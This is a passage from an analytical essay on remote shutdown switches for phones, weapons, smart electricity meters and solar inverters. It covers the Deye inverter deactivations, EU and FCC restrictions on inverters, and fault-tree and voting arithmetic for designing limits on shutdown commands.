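That answer deals with forged messages, but not with an enemy who bribes or hacks the people who hold the key. If the weapon needs renewals, an enemy may not need the key, because jamming the signal for long enough also shuts the weapon down. The length of the permission involves the usual trade-off. ISIS took the dam about two months after Mosul, so tanks with a 90-day permission could still have fought there. A 30-day permission would have stopped them, along with any Iraqi tank that had spent a month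 cut off from the satellites. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison, since they sit unused for decades and their owners can accept a slow and elaborate release.

Deterrence adds little to the case for a switch, because ISIS did not take the tanks for their resale value and would have taken Mosul whether or not they worked. The case therefore rests on the harm a switch would prevent after a capture. The essay points out that this could backfire, because governments that trust the switch might export more weapons, and somebody might then find a way around it. A switch makes most sense for equipment that can wait for a renewal, and least for weapons that troops need when they are surrounded.

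### From a phone to a bus or a power plant

The person who locks a phone is normally its owner. The industry's *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, written for Minnesota's legislature, notes that an iPhone carries out a remote lock or erasure "only in response to the user's command", though this depends partly on Apple's conduct because Apple runs the servers. An owner who locks a phone by mistake bears the inconvenience and can undo it with a password. Ford's Start Inhibit works in much the same way when the owner triggers it from the app. A vendor that stops a city's buses, by contrast, does not bear the inconvenience to passengers.

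Falling phone thefts are weak evidence for remote shutdown of buses or power plants, because theft for resale is not a major risk for either. Supporters have to base their case on defects, misuse and attacks instead. They also have to explain why the vendor can't simply ask the operator to stop. That isn't an option with phone thieves, but a power plant usually has staff on duty who can shut it down and who know what depends on it. Supporters would have to point to dangers that the vendor can see and the operator can't, and that develop too fast for a phone call.

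Supporters of remote shutdown also have to show that stopping a system does less harm than letting it continue, including when the vendor is wrong to stop it. California could require phones to keep emergency calls working while locked, but a power plant that has shut down can't keep supplying a hospital.

Remote shutdown also requires trust in whoever controls it. Schneier asked in 2013 whether people could trust governments not to disable phones for other reasons, or phone companies not to disable the phones of customers who were behind on their bills. California's law gave owners the right to turn the lock off and applied an existing statute on service interruptions to any government request to cut service through it. A vendor that wants the same trust from a bus company would have to let the company refuse or reverse a shutdown, or explain why the company should have less control over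 its buses than phone owners have over their phones.

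## The case that remote shutdown is a single point of failure

Critics of remote shutdown worry more about an attacker breaking into Apple than about one breaking into individual phone accounts. If a vendor can stop every unit it has sold, so can anyone who controls the vendor or its signing key. An intruder could steal the key, a government could order the company to send the command, or a new owner could send it for its own reasons, and in each case the command would carry a genuine signature.

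All the units also stop at once, which makes the loss much harder to absorb. Suppose a vendor has sold 10,000 presses, and ordinary faults keep each one idle on 1 percent of days. About 100 are idle on a typical day and almost never more than 150, so 150 spares would cover nearly every day. Then suppose that once in ten years somebody misuses the remote command and stops every press for a day. That adds fewer than three idle presses a day to the long-run average, but when it happens all 10,000 stop and the spares hardly help. A vendor therefore can't answer the critics by citing its excellent average reliability.

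### Two early warnings

The security writer Bruce Schneier made an early version of this case in *Kill Switches and Remote Control* (2008), though he later gave phone locks conditional support. The in-car service OnStar was about to let the police shut off engines remotely, and Microsoft had applied for a patent on "Digital Manners Policies", broadcast orders that could silence phones in restaurants or block cameras in museums. Schneier objected to "giving one device authority over other devices". Somebody has to decide who gets that authority and whether owners can override it. He also assumed that the controlling devices would end up in the wrong hands. A burglar, for example, might use a no-photography order to stop a security camera from recording.

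Schneier also thought such control was easier to build in closed, specialized systems such as OnStar or military hardware. One vendor's fleet is such a system, so his essay alone doesn't show that it is insecure.

Two years later, in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria examined a system run by a few large companies. Energy suppliers were starting to install smart electricity meters with a remote off switch, mainly so they could move non-paying customers to a prepayment tariff without a court order or a home visit. Britain planned to replace 47 million meters, according to Light Blue Touchpaper (2010), the blog where Anderson announced the paper.

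In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, an intruder takes over the central computer that controls the electricity meters and uses it to cut off every home's supply. The intruder then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so the suppliers can't switch the power back on. Electricians have to bridge the meters house by house, and some homes stay without power for weeks. Anderson and Fuloria thought that a hostile state, terrorists, environmental activists, a blackmailer or a disgruntled former employee might attempt this. A bad software update could also cut off the supply by accident. They wrote that an internet provider can restore 100 failed routers in a few hours, but the same fault in 8 million meters would be catastrophic.

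Recovery is the hardest part of the problem. If each of Britain's six big suppliers could take over the others' meters in an emergency, anyone who stole one supplier's key could take over every supplier's meters. Anderson and Fuloria suggested requiring two parties to agree to a takeover, and using equipment that normally allows only a few thousand a day. That cap would slow a rescue as well as an attack. With a cap of 4,000 a day in place, moving a supplier's four million customers to a new key would take 1,000 days. Another option is an emergency "on" button in every home, but people could use it to avoid paying.

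### Why inverters have remote control

Solar inverters are now the best test of the argument. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current that matches the grid's voltage and frequency. Manufacturers connect to inverters remotely to repair software and diagnose faults, and owners use the connection to monitor their output. Companies called aggregators use it to run thousands of rooftop systems as one "virtual power plant", raising or lowering their output as the grid requires. A new German law will require remote control for installations as small as 100 kilowatts. Removing remote control would create a different danger, because grid operators sometimes need to reduce solar output.

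*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, examines who has this access. For systems on homes and small businesses, the manufacturer usually has full access through its cloud service and decides how much access everyone else gets. At plants above one megawatt, the manufacturer normally loses direct access once the plant is running, though it still supplies the software updates. In 2024, about 65 percent of Europe's solar capacity was on roofs, where there is rarely a professional operator to notice a strange command.

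### The Deye shutdown

On November 15, 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in several countries. Their screens showed a message that the units were not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, with a contact for each country, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*.

The shutdown arose from a dispute over distribution. Deye manufactures inverters for Sol-Ark, which has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Other companies sold Deye-branded units there anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court to enforce its rights. Early reports blamed Sol-Ark for the shutdown, but BornCity added in a correction that no Sol-Ark inverters were affected and that Sol-Ark probably could not disable Deye's. Sol-Ark said that it "has no control over Deye's actions", according to heise online's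 *Photovoltaics*, and it offered the affected owners discounted replacements.

Deye told heise online that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed the message, and that it had not remotely controlled any of them. It said each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorized and displays the message automatically if the check fails. Deye gave safety as the reason, since the units lacked the certification that American rules require. A rival vendor, EG4 Electronics (2024), said that system messages had referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests a commercial motive. EG4 had an interest in the matter and used its statement to promise never to disable inverters sold through its own channels.

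Deye's denial depends on a narrow meaning of control. If Deye decides which units pass the check, stopping those that fail is remote shutdown, even if no employee triggered it that day. The inverters had been working until then, so something must have changed, perhaps a date stored in their software or a list that Deye sent them. Deye did not explain to heise online what changed.

It is also unclear how many inverters stopped. Deye admitted to a few, while one early headline reported that all Deye inverters in the United States had been disabled, and no independent count has settled the question. Owners also reported stopped inverters in Canada and Panama, contradicting Deye's claim that all were in the United States. One BornCity reader described waiting 16 days in Costa Rica, without power or running water, before Deye supplied a code to restart a European-model inverter. The comment is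 unverified, but if it is true, American certification rules can't explain the shutdown.

Deye inverters in Germany stopped for a better reason, which was that Deye had left a required safety relay out of some small balcony systems. An automatic update stopped some of these systems from feeding in electricity, particularly those without the external relay box Deye had supplied as a remedy. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, the update arrived even where owners had tried to prevent it by blocking an address in their firewall.

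Nothing suggests that either event disturbed a grid. But the November case shows that a vendor's authorization system can disable equipment in several countries at about the same time, over a dispute that the people who lost power had no part in.

### How much power could one vendor switch off?

A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. When a power station fails, the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz until other plants make up the difference. According to SolarPower Europe's report, the European grid must hold 3 gigawatts (GW) in reserve for such failures, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. In 2023, two French nuclear units tripped together and the grid lost 2.66 GW. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which the grid starts automatically cutting off customers. DNV assumes that a sudden loss of more than 10 GW would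 most likely start a cascade of failures, though it calls that figure an estimate that needs more research.

Six Chinese manufacturers shipped inverters with a combined capacity of 219 GW to Europe from 2015 to 2023, more than 70 times the reserve. But that comparison is misleading, because a vendor can't reach every unit it has shipped and solar panels rarely produce at full capacity. A fairer estimate of the sudden loss is

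*L* = *S* × *r* × *c* × *u*

where *S* is the capacity shipped, *r* the share on roofs, *c* the share connected to the internet, and *u* the output at that moment as a share of capacity. DNV assumes that *c* is 70 percent, and suspects that it is really above 90. It applies the 70 percent to everything a manufacturer has shipped, with no allowance for large plants or for the weather. The last column below uses the European average of 65 percent for *r* and, as an illustration of a sunny noon, half output for *u*.

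| Manufacturer | Home country | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 (GW) | Within reach at 70 percent (GW) | Roofs only, at half output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 | 80 | 26 |
| Sungrow | China | 54 | 38 | 12 |
| SMA | Germany | 30 | 21 | 7 |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 | 18 | 6 |
| GoodWe | China | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Six Chinese makers together | China | 219 | 153 | 50 |

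Even on the stricter estimate, each of these manufacturers could remove more than the reserve, and Huawei or Sungrow could remove more than 10 GW. Huawei's figure falls to about 5 GW on a dull day with output at a tenth of capacity, and to zero at night, but an attacker can wait for a sunny day.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out large plants, which a malicious software update could still reach. It could also be too high. By the end of 2023, 350 GW of inverters had been shipped to Europe, but Europe had only 337 GW of solar power installed a year later, so some of those inverters must have been in warehouses or already replaced. Britain and the Nordic countries also run separate grids, so the loss would not all fall on one grid. But even if the 26 GW estimate for Huawei were eight times too high, the loss would still exceed the reserve.

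DNV's simulations showed a grid that is "quite resilient" against sudden losses of generation, and DNV was more concerned about voltage. Inverters can raise or lower the local voltage, and if many switched from one to the other at once, the swings might trip other power stations. DNV kept the detailed results out of the public version because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't check them. If DNV is right, an attacker could do more damage by leaving the inverters on with the wrong settings than by shutting them off.

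### The comparison with Spain

Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025. Less than three weeks later, Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis argued in *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025) that the Chinese vendors could remotely shut down Europe's grid. He cited the 219 GW and wrote that "Spain's grid collapsed after a 2.2 GW drop".

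The official investigation doesn't support the first half of that argument. A 49-member panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the European association of grid operators, blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and a series of generator disconnections. "There is no single cause," ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, said (Euronews, 2026). He had said the previous October that nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*.

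The Spanish grid collapse is better evidence for DNV's concern about voltage than for Groothuis's comparison. The panel's earlier factual report recorded sudden losses of more than 2.5 GW, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, but the immediate cause of the collapse was a surge in voltage, and the lost generation was one part of the cascade. The French loss of 2023 was larger than 2.2 GW and caused no blackout. A grid does not collapse at a fixed number of gigawatts lost, because the outcome depends on how well the grid is controlling its voltage at the time.

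### Restrictions in Brussels and Washington

In April 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance that bars EU money for solar and battery projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. A supplier is high-risk if it is owned or controlled by companies from a country that the EU has publicly accused of malicious behavior in cyberspace, according to pv Europe. An official named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia and said the evidence was partly classified, Pacheco reported in *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*. The Commission said it feared "a remote shutdown of member states' networks", according to Abnett, Twidale and Chestney in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*.

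The guidance covers loans from the European Investment Bank, but governments can still buy Chinese inverters with their own money. In September the Commission rejected calls for a delay, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026), and kept the November 1 deadline. That date applies to grid-connected projects, and off-grid projects follow in April 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). Pacheco describes April as the start of full restrictions on new contracts. *Chinesische Wechselrichter und Batteriezellen* (2026) reports that officials were still discussing wider limits in late November.

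The United States went further in one respect. On July 28, 2026, the FCC (2026), which must authorize devices that emit radio signals, added all foreign-produced power inverters to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. It acted on a finding by security agencies that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" or collect data through them. It also listed foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines, because someone might use them for surveillance or "remotely commandeer" them.

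New models on the list can't get the authorization they need for sale in the United States. People can still import, sell and use models that already have it, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). Foreign producers can apply for an exemption. The Department of War can grant one for either category, but the Department of Homeland Security can do so only for inverters.

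The European measure is based on who owns or controls the supplier, which bears directly on who could order a shutdown. The American measure is based on where the device was made, "regardless of the nationality of the producer". It covers inverters a German company makes in Germany, but a Chinese-owned company could in principle avoid the listing by manufacturing in the United States and keep the same access to its customers' inverters. Neither measure removes anyone's access to inverters already in use, which in Europe include more than 200 GW of Chinese-made capacity.

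### Replies from vendors and the solar industry

China's commerce ministry said it "refuses to accept" the European restriction, and an official statement quoted in ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* complained that the EU had acted "without any factual evidence". Sungrow said it strictly follows EU rules. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels said that treating inverters as a geopolitical matter threatens fair competition. The complaint about evidence has some merit, since the Commission has kept part of its case secret. Even SolarPower Europe, whose own report had recommended limits on remote control from outside the EU, objects to the lack of a written justification in its *Statement* (2026). But Europe is not alone in its concern, since China itself does not allow remote control of devices in its power grid, according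 to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*.

Cost is a weaker objection. Abnett and colleagues report that European inverters cost 20 to 40 percent more than Chinese ones. Inverters make up about 5 percent of the cost of a large solar project, so switching to European ones should add 1 to 2 percent to the total, in line with the Commission's estimate. Delays may matter more than prices. The head of the Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, predicted that installations would fall by at least two-thirds over the next few years. According to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026), the research firm Wood Mackenzie expects a loss of only 3 percent across the EU between 2027 and 2030, and at least 5 percent in central and eastern Europe.

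A better objection is that Western inverters have the same function. "All inverter companies, they do have something like a kill switch," Christoph Podewils, who heads a lobby group for European manufacturers, told DW (*Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk*, 2026). His members would profit from a ban on Chinese competitors, which makes the admission more credible. Replacing Huawei with SMA would protect against an order from Beijing, where a law requires companies to support intelligence work. It would protect much less against someone who stole the vendor's credentials, because the total capacity of SMA's inverters also exceeds the reserve.

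Splitting purchases among several brands helps only if the brands don't share a channel. Solarman, an independent cloud service for managing solar systems, has access to roughly 200 GW of capacity. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws that let them take over any Solarman account, according to SolarPower Europe's report. An attacker who had found those flaws first could have reached inverters from many manufacturers without breaking into any manufacturer's servers.

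Defenders of the vendors also point out that having a capability is different from using it. DW knows of no case in which anyone used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. In 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. DNV has found no intentional back door in its own tests, and notes that manufacturers often add a cellular link for reliability and document it poorly. Such a device proves that another channel exists, but is little evidence of why it was added.

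DNV rated sabotage with a vendor's cooperation as trivially easy and potentially devastating, but gave it the lowest of five scores for likelihood, partly because the victim could treat it as a declaration of war. That judgment seems reasonable in peacetime but is less reassuring once a war has begun. The clean record so far is also weak evidence about the risk of a deliberate attack.

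## The case for remote shutdown with built-in limits

With both Apple's phone lock and Deye's authorization check, the product checks whether it may run, and the vendor controls the answer. The lock probably prevented some robberies, while Deye's check left owners without power, apparently because of a sales dispute. People who hold the third position think that whether such a function is a safeguard or a hazard depends on its design: how many units one command can stop, who has to agree to it, how soon it takes effect, and how a stopped unit gets running again.

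In 2010, Anderson and Fuloria proposed keeping the off switch in electricity meters but sharing control of it among several parties, limiting how fast anyone could use it, and letting people override it at home. They also wanted regulators to require a safety case, a written argument that the vendor has analyzed every way an attacker could cut off the supply and can recover from each one.

They gave few numbers, but engineers who design emergency shutdowns for refineries and nuclear plants have long had ways to calculate the benefits and drawbacks of adding a second channel or a second approver.

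### Fault trees and IEC 61508

To draw a fault tree, an engineer writes down one unwanted event, such as "every press stops for no good reason", and works backward to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that can each produce the event alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The engineer then looks for the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event. If a single cause is enough, it is a single point of failure.

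For a vendor's fleet of stamping presses, the fault tree might have four causes under an OR gate: a thief steals the signing key, an employee enters a region instead of a serial number, a bug makes the server repeat an order, or the vendor sends out a faulty update. Each is a single point of failure. Requiring a second employee to approve each stop order puts the entry error under an AND gate, because two people have to miss it, but doesn't protect against the faulty update.

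The US nuclear industry took up calculations of this kind after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became its standard text. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from making more until after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

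IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical and electronic systems that keep equipment safe. It sorts safety functions into four levels according to how often they fail when needed, and each level is ten times as demanding as the one below. The current edition dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next edition. The standard's publisher, IEC, lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes.

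### What a second channel gains and costs

Suppose a channel that can stop a press develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years, and somebody tests it once a year. On average, a fault arises halfway between tests and stays hidden for six months, so the probability that the channel is broken when someone needs it is 1/50 × 1/2, or 0.01. With a test only every ten years, it would be nearly 0.1. Faults in remote shutdown can stay hidden for a long time because a vendor may go years without using it.

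The press could instead have two such channels, perhaps a mobile link and a wired one, each with its own relay. Each misses a needed stop with probability *p* = 0.01 and causes a false stop in a given year with probability 0.01.

If either channel can stop the press, a missed stop requires both to fail, which has probability *p*² = 0.0001. But a false stop requires only one faulty channel, so its probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or about 0.02. If both channels have to agree, the probability of a missed stop rises to about 0.02 and that of a false stop falls to 0.0001.

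A third channel gets around some of this. If any two of three channels can stop the press, an error of either kind requires at least two of them to go wrong, with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003.

PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for oil refiners, points out that this is much better than a single channel on both counts, but that on each count at least one of the two-channel designs does as well or better.

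All of these figures assume that the channels fail independently. Engineers usually describe the exception with a number called beta (*β*), the share of failures that hit all the channels at once. Both links might use the same power supply, for instance, or run the same faulty software. If either channel can stop the press, the probability of a missed stop becomes roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

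With *β* at 10 percent, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.00008. Missed stops are therefore about eleven times as likely as in the simple calculation, which is enough to lower the design by one level in IEC 61508.

| How the press stops | Missed stop, independent failures | Missed stop, 10% common-cause | False stop, independent failures | False stop, 10% common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
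| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Both of two | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

Adding more channels hardly helps after that. A system with a hundred channels, any one of which could stop the press, would still miss about one needed stop in a thousand, because the *βp* term doesn't shrink. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) have the same structure. Their term for independent failures is three times as large when two of three channels must work as when either of two is enough, but the common-cause term is the same. A vendor with two channels therefore gains more by finding out what they share than by adding a third.

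The best arrangement depends on the harm each error does. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) tells designers to weigh the level of safety they need against the rate and consequences of false stops. But according to Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, safety engineers are often preoccupied with missed stops, and neither IEC 61508 nor its counterpart for process plants gives a formula for the rate of false ones. Paying less attention to false stops makes sense at a chemical reactor, where they mostly cost money, but not in a system that can halt a city's buses.

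### Ten thousand small faults or one large one

The common-cause problem is much bigger for a fleet. Suppose each of 10,000 presses has a faulty relay that stops it with probability 0.001 a year, independently of the rest. About ten presses stop in an average year, and the number almost always falls between 3 and 20. Now suppose the relays are perfect, but the vendor's server has a probability of 0.001 a year of stopping all the presses. The average is still ten a year, but all 10,000 presses stop in about one year in a thousand, and none stop in the other years.

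Splitting the fleet into 100 batches, each with its own server and key, leaves the average loss at ten presses a year. Some batch now stops about once in ten years, but that stops only 100 presses. The vendor has replaced a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent losses, which is an improvement wherever harm grows faster than the number of machines stopped. Harm grows this way on a power grid once the lost supply exceeds the reserve, which is 3 gigawatts in Europe. Huawei's rooftop inverters might supply 26 gigawatts at noon on a sunny day, so Huawei would need at least nine separately controlled batches to keep each one within that reserve.

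The batches also have to be independent in practice. If one failure in ten hits every batch at once, the vendor still loses the whole fleet about once in 10,000 years, instead of once in 1,000. And if the vendor stores all 100 keys on one computer, an intruder who gets into that computer controls the whole fleet.

### The limits and their price

The calculations support using separate keys and requiring more than one approver. The other limits address what happens after a false command is sent. Each of them also hinders a necessary shutdown.

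| Limit | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for each batch | A stolen key stops one batch | A justified fleet-wide stop needs every key |
| Approval by several parties | One thief or one typing error can't stop a machine | An absent approver can block a needed stop |
| A cap on units stopped per hour | Staff have time to notice a false command | Dangerous units late in the queue keep running |
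| A grace period before the stop | The operator can object, finish a job or bring in a spare | A thief gets the same warning |
| A local override | Someone at the machine can undo a mistaken stop | A careless operator can restart a dangerous machine |
| Logs the vendor can't alter | Investigators can find out who stopped what, and why | Somebody has to keep them and read them |
| A tested way back | A false stop lasts hours instead of weeks | Drills interrupt work, and the release key is one more thing to steal |

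If a vendor with 10,000 presses caps remote shutdowns at 1 percent of its machines an hour, and its staff catch a false command after two hours, 200 presses stop instead of 10,000. But if a defect requires stopping them all, that takes 100 hours, just over four days.

A higher cap speeds up the emergency stop and makes the false one worse, so there is a best value in between. Let *N* be the number of presses, *k* the cap per hour, and *D* the hours staff need to catch a false command. Say that false fleet-wide commands arrive *f* times a year and each wrongly stopped press costs *a*. Real emergencies arrive *g* times a year, and a dangerous press does harm *b* for every hour it keeps running. A press waits *N*/2*k* hours on average in an emergency, so the yearly harm is

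*f* × *a* × *k* × *D* + *g* × *b* × *N*²/2*k*,

and the cap that makes it smallest is

*k* = *N* × √(*gb* / 2*faD*).

Suppose false commands and emergencies are equally rare, staff need two hours to cancel a false command, and stopping a healthy press does as much harm as letting a defective one run for 100 hours. The best limit is then to shut down at most 5 percent of the presses an hour. A false command would stop 1,000 of the 10,000 presses before staff cancelled it, and stopping all of them in an emergency would take 20 hours.

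Nobody knows *f* or *g* with confidence, especially when the false command would come from a hostile state. Because the formula takes a square root, a guess that is wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the best cap by only a factor of 10. A more serious weakness is that the formula assigns the same harm to the thousandth stopped press as to the first. Where there is a threshold, as on a grid, the designer should first make sure that *k* × *D* stays below it.

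The voting arithmetic for channels also applies to approvers. An approver who is asleep can cause a missed stop, and one who approves every request can cause a false stop. Requiring two approvals out of three is again a reasonable compromise. Beta is probably high if all three approvers work for the vendor, because they use the same login system, see the same mistaken serial number and report to the same manager. An approver from the operator or a regulator would have less in common with them.

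Anderson and Fuloria borrowed the idea of shared control from nuclear weapons, where planners worry that an attack on the leadership will leave nobody able to order their use. With meters, the worry is instead that nobody will be able to switch them back on. One solution they suggested was a backup key, like the one Microsoft kept offline in a vault in case somebody stole the key that signs Windows updates. The backup key for meters would be kept in a bank vault that could be opened only after the energy regulator had applied to a court.

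Their grace period was fourteen days' notice on the meter before a supplier could move a customer to prepayment, so that a mass attack by that route would become obvious days before the power went out. For the override, they pointed to the red button on existing prepayment meters. Pressing it when the meter is empty releases about 20 kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly two days in a typical British home. Because the amount is limited, this also avoids most of the problems with an emergency "on" button.

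They also suggested a simpler option, giving the vendor a weaker command. When electricity is scarce, a supplier could raise a customer's price tenfold for two hours instead of cutting off the supply. Most people would use less, anyone who badly needed power would still have it, and an attacker would have no off command to steal. By the same reasoning, a command that slows a press or keeps it from starting the next job is better than one that cuts its power. Weaker commands also need limits. If an intruder sets a prepayment meter to an enormous price, the credit runs out and the supply stops, so limits have to cover every command that can stop a machine, even indirectly.

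### Limits in Britain's smart meters

Britain's smart meters now have several of these limits, and outsiders can see how they work in the industry's published rulebook, the Smart Energy Code. All suppliers' orders to meters pass through the Data Communications Company (DCC), which runs the network.

Each meter stores separate credentials for its supplier and for several other parties, including one for recovery. The *GB Companion Specification* from SECCo, the company that administers the code, allows a meter to carry out a remote command only if the sender's role permits that command. A thief with a network operator's key therefore can't give commands reserved for suppliers.

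Sending a sensitive command takes two organizations. Under the UK government's *Service Request Processing Document* (2015), the supplier makes a request and gets back a command the meter can read. The supplier may sign that command only after checking that it is substantively identical to the request. An intruder in the middle who replaced a price change with a disconnection would succeed only if the supplier skipped the check.

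SECCo's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* describes the most interesting limit, a cap on critical commands. A SECCo guide to meter alerts uses "critical" for matters that affect the supply, involve fraud or compromise the device's security. For each type of critical command, a supplier tells the DCC how many it expects to send in a given period. If the supplier exceeds that number, the DCC quarantines the excess messages until the supplier marks each one for release or deletion. The DCC also sets its own limits.

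Raising the number is deliberately slow, and the procedure allows no exceptions. The supplier has to submit a signed file, and if the figures look out of line with the guidance, the DCC phones a senior person at the supplier to check them. An ordinary change takes up to 72 hours. An urgent change takes up to 24 hours and needs a written justification. Releasing quarantined messages can take another 24 hours after the supplier replies.

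Suppliers were supposed to set a limit for every critical command, but until June 2023, if one left a line out of its file, the DCC's computers applied no limit to that command. A missing line now means a limit of zero, according to Smart DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023). A supplier that forgets a line will notice because its own commands are blocked, whereas before it had no protection and no reason to notice. A limit can still be set too high to be useful. The guide's sample lines, which show suppliers how to format the file, set a limit of 999,999 messages a day for one type of request, and a supplier that copied them would be protected against very little.

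Quarantine also catches legitimate commands. SECCo's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) describes complaints from the supplier ScottishPower. The DCC announced a quarantine by email, and if nobody read it, the supplier's computers would treat the messages as lost and keep resending them, which could clog the network. Reading the emails at all hours would take more security-cleared staff. The proposed remedy was an automatic alert, which would cost the DCC an estimated £980,000, or about two pence for each of the 47 million meters that Britain planned to replace. Cost is therefore not a strong argument against caps, at least in an industry of this size.

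These documents are evidence that an industry can work under a cap with tens of millions of units, but not that the cap would stop a capable intruder. Reconnection is also harder to judge from the rules. Hunn, a critic of Britain's meter program, recalls in *When Smart Meters get Hacked* that he asked utilities what they would do if a million meters disconnected, and they answered that it couldn't happen. In another essay, *Squirrels, Grid Security and a Stuffed Rudd*, he adds that switching a million meters back on together could do more damage than the disconnection, because the grid operator wouldn't know how much power they were about to draw. If he is right, reconnection needs a cap as well, and somebody should rehearse it before it is needed.

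### When the emergency is real

People who see remote shutdown as a safeguard object that limits do the most harm when the vendor needs the function. Suppose a vendor discovers that all 10,000 of its presses have a cracked brake. If it can shut down only 1 percent of them an hour, the average press keeps running for another 50 hours, or 500,000 press-hours in total. If the crack injures someone once every 100,000 press-hours, five people get hurt because of the cap.

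The vendor can reduce that number. It can still tell every factory at once to press the red button, so the cap matters only for factories that don't read the message or don't care. It can stop the presses with the oldest brakes first. It can also use the British arrangement, in which somebody outside the vendor can approve a higher limit. If approval takes 24 hours, 2,400 presses will have stopped by then and the rest will stop together. This cuts the total to about 211,000 press-hours and the expected injuries from five to two. People who would impose the cap should acknowledge the expected injuries that remain.

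None of this helps with a battery that will catch fire within the hour. That battery needs a local cutoff, like the red button on the press.

Theft calls for different limits. An owner whose press has been stolen wants it stopped immediately, without a grace period that warns the thief or a red button that the thief can push. Stopping one press also doesn't endanger an economy. It seems sensible to let a single order through quickly once the vendor has checked the owner's identity, and to require more approvals as the number of orders grows. The count has to cover all the orders sent over a period, as it does in Britain, or an intruder could stop the whole fleet by reporting 10,000 separate thefts.

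### An intruder who can rewrite the limits

Critics who see a single point of failure are harder to answer when they object that the limits can be removed. If the cap is a line of code on the vendor's server, whoever takes over the server can delete it. The grace period and the override are software in the press, but the vendor can replace that software with an update. Anderson and Fuloria recognized this difficulty. After proposing the backup key, they asked what would happen if their environmental activist took a job at the energy company instead of stealing its key.

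The voting arithmetic covers only chance failures, not deliberate attacks. IEC states that IEC 61508 sets no requirements for malevolent action beyond the analysis of hazards and risks. The fault tree is still useful because it lists the combinations of failures that are enough to stop the fleet, whether by accident or attack. To assess an attack, the designer counts how many separate organizations or devices an intruder would have to take over, instead of multiplying probabilities.

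By that count, many limits add no protection. Suppose a stop order needs signatures from the vendor, the operator and a regulator, but the vendor can send updates alone. One branch of the tree is an AND gate with three inputs, the other is an update with a single input, and an OR gate joins them. The intruder still needs to compromise only one organization, the vendor.

Something outside the vendor's control therefore has to enforce the limit. Another company can do this, as the DCC does for British suppliers. The operator can hold back traffic to its own machines, as Ruter expects to do with its buses, and some proposals for AI chips would require several parties to sign each license. The machine can also enforce some limits itself. A press can't detect how many others have received the same order, but it can wait a random time of up to 100 hours before carrying it out. If 10,000 presses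 do this, about 1 percent of them stop each hour, without a central server to count them. The delay would have to apply to every order the owner hasn't consented to, because an intruder could send the order to each press separately.

The random delay is dependable only if an update can't remove it. Anderson and Fuloria described a typical electricity meter as having a measuring unit, which is calibrated at the factory and can't be upgraded afterward, and a communications unit, which the supplier can upgrade. A press could keep its delay and its override in a similar fixed unit, but a mistake in that unit would remain until a technician replaced it.

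The alternative is to require a second signature and a gradual release for updates, as for stop orders. These limits would also have slowed a faulty update, so they are worth having even if no intruder ever appears. But they delay repairs to security holes, and intruders can exploit those holes in the days before the repairs arrive.

Giving another organization control of the limit also means having to trust that organization. Anyone who breaks into the DCC can block messages from every supplier, including messages to switch the power back on. Anderson and Fuloria considered who might hold the final key, from the regulator to the meter makers, and concluded that "the chain has to stop somewhere". They wondered whether the regulator or the meter makers would still want the job once it came with liability.

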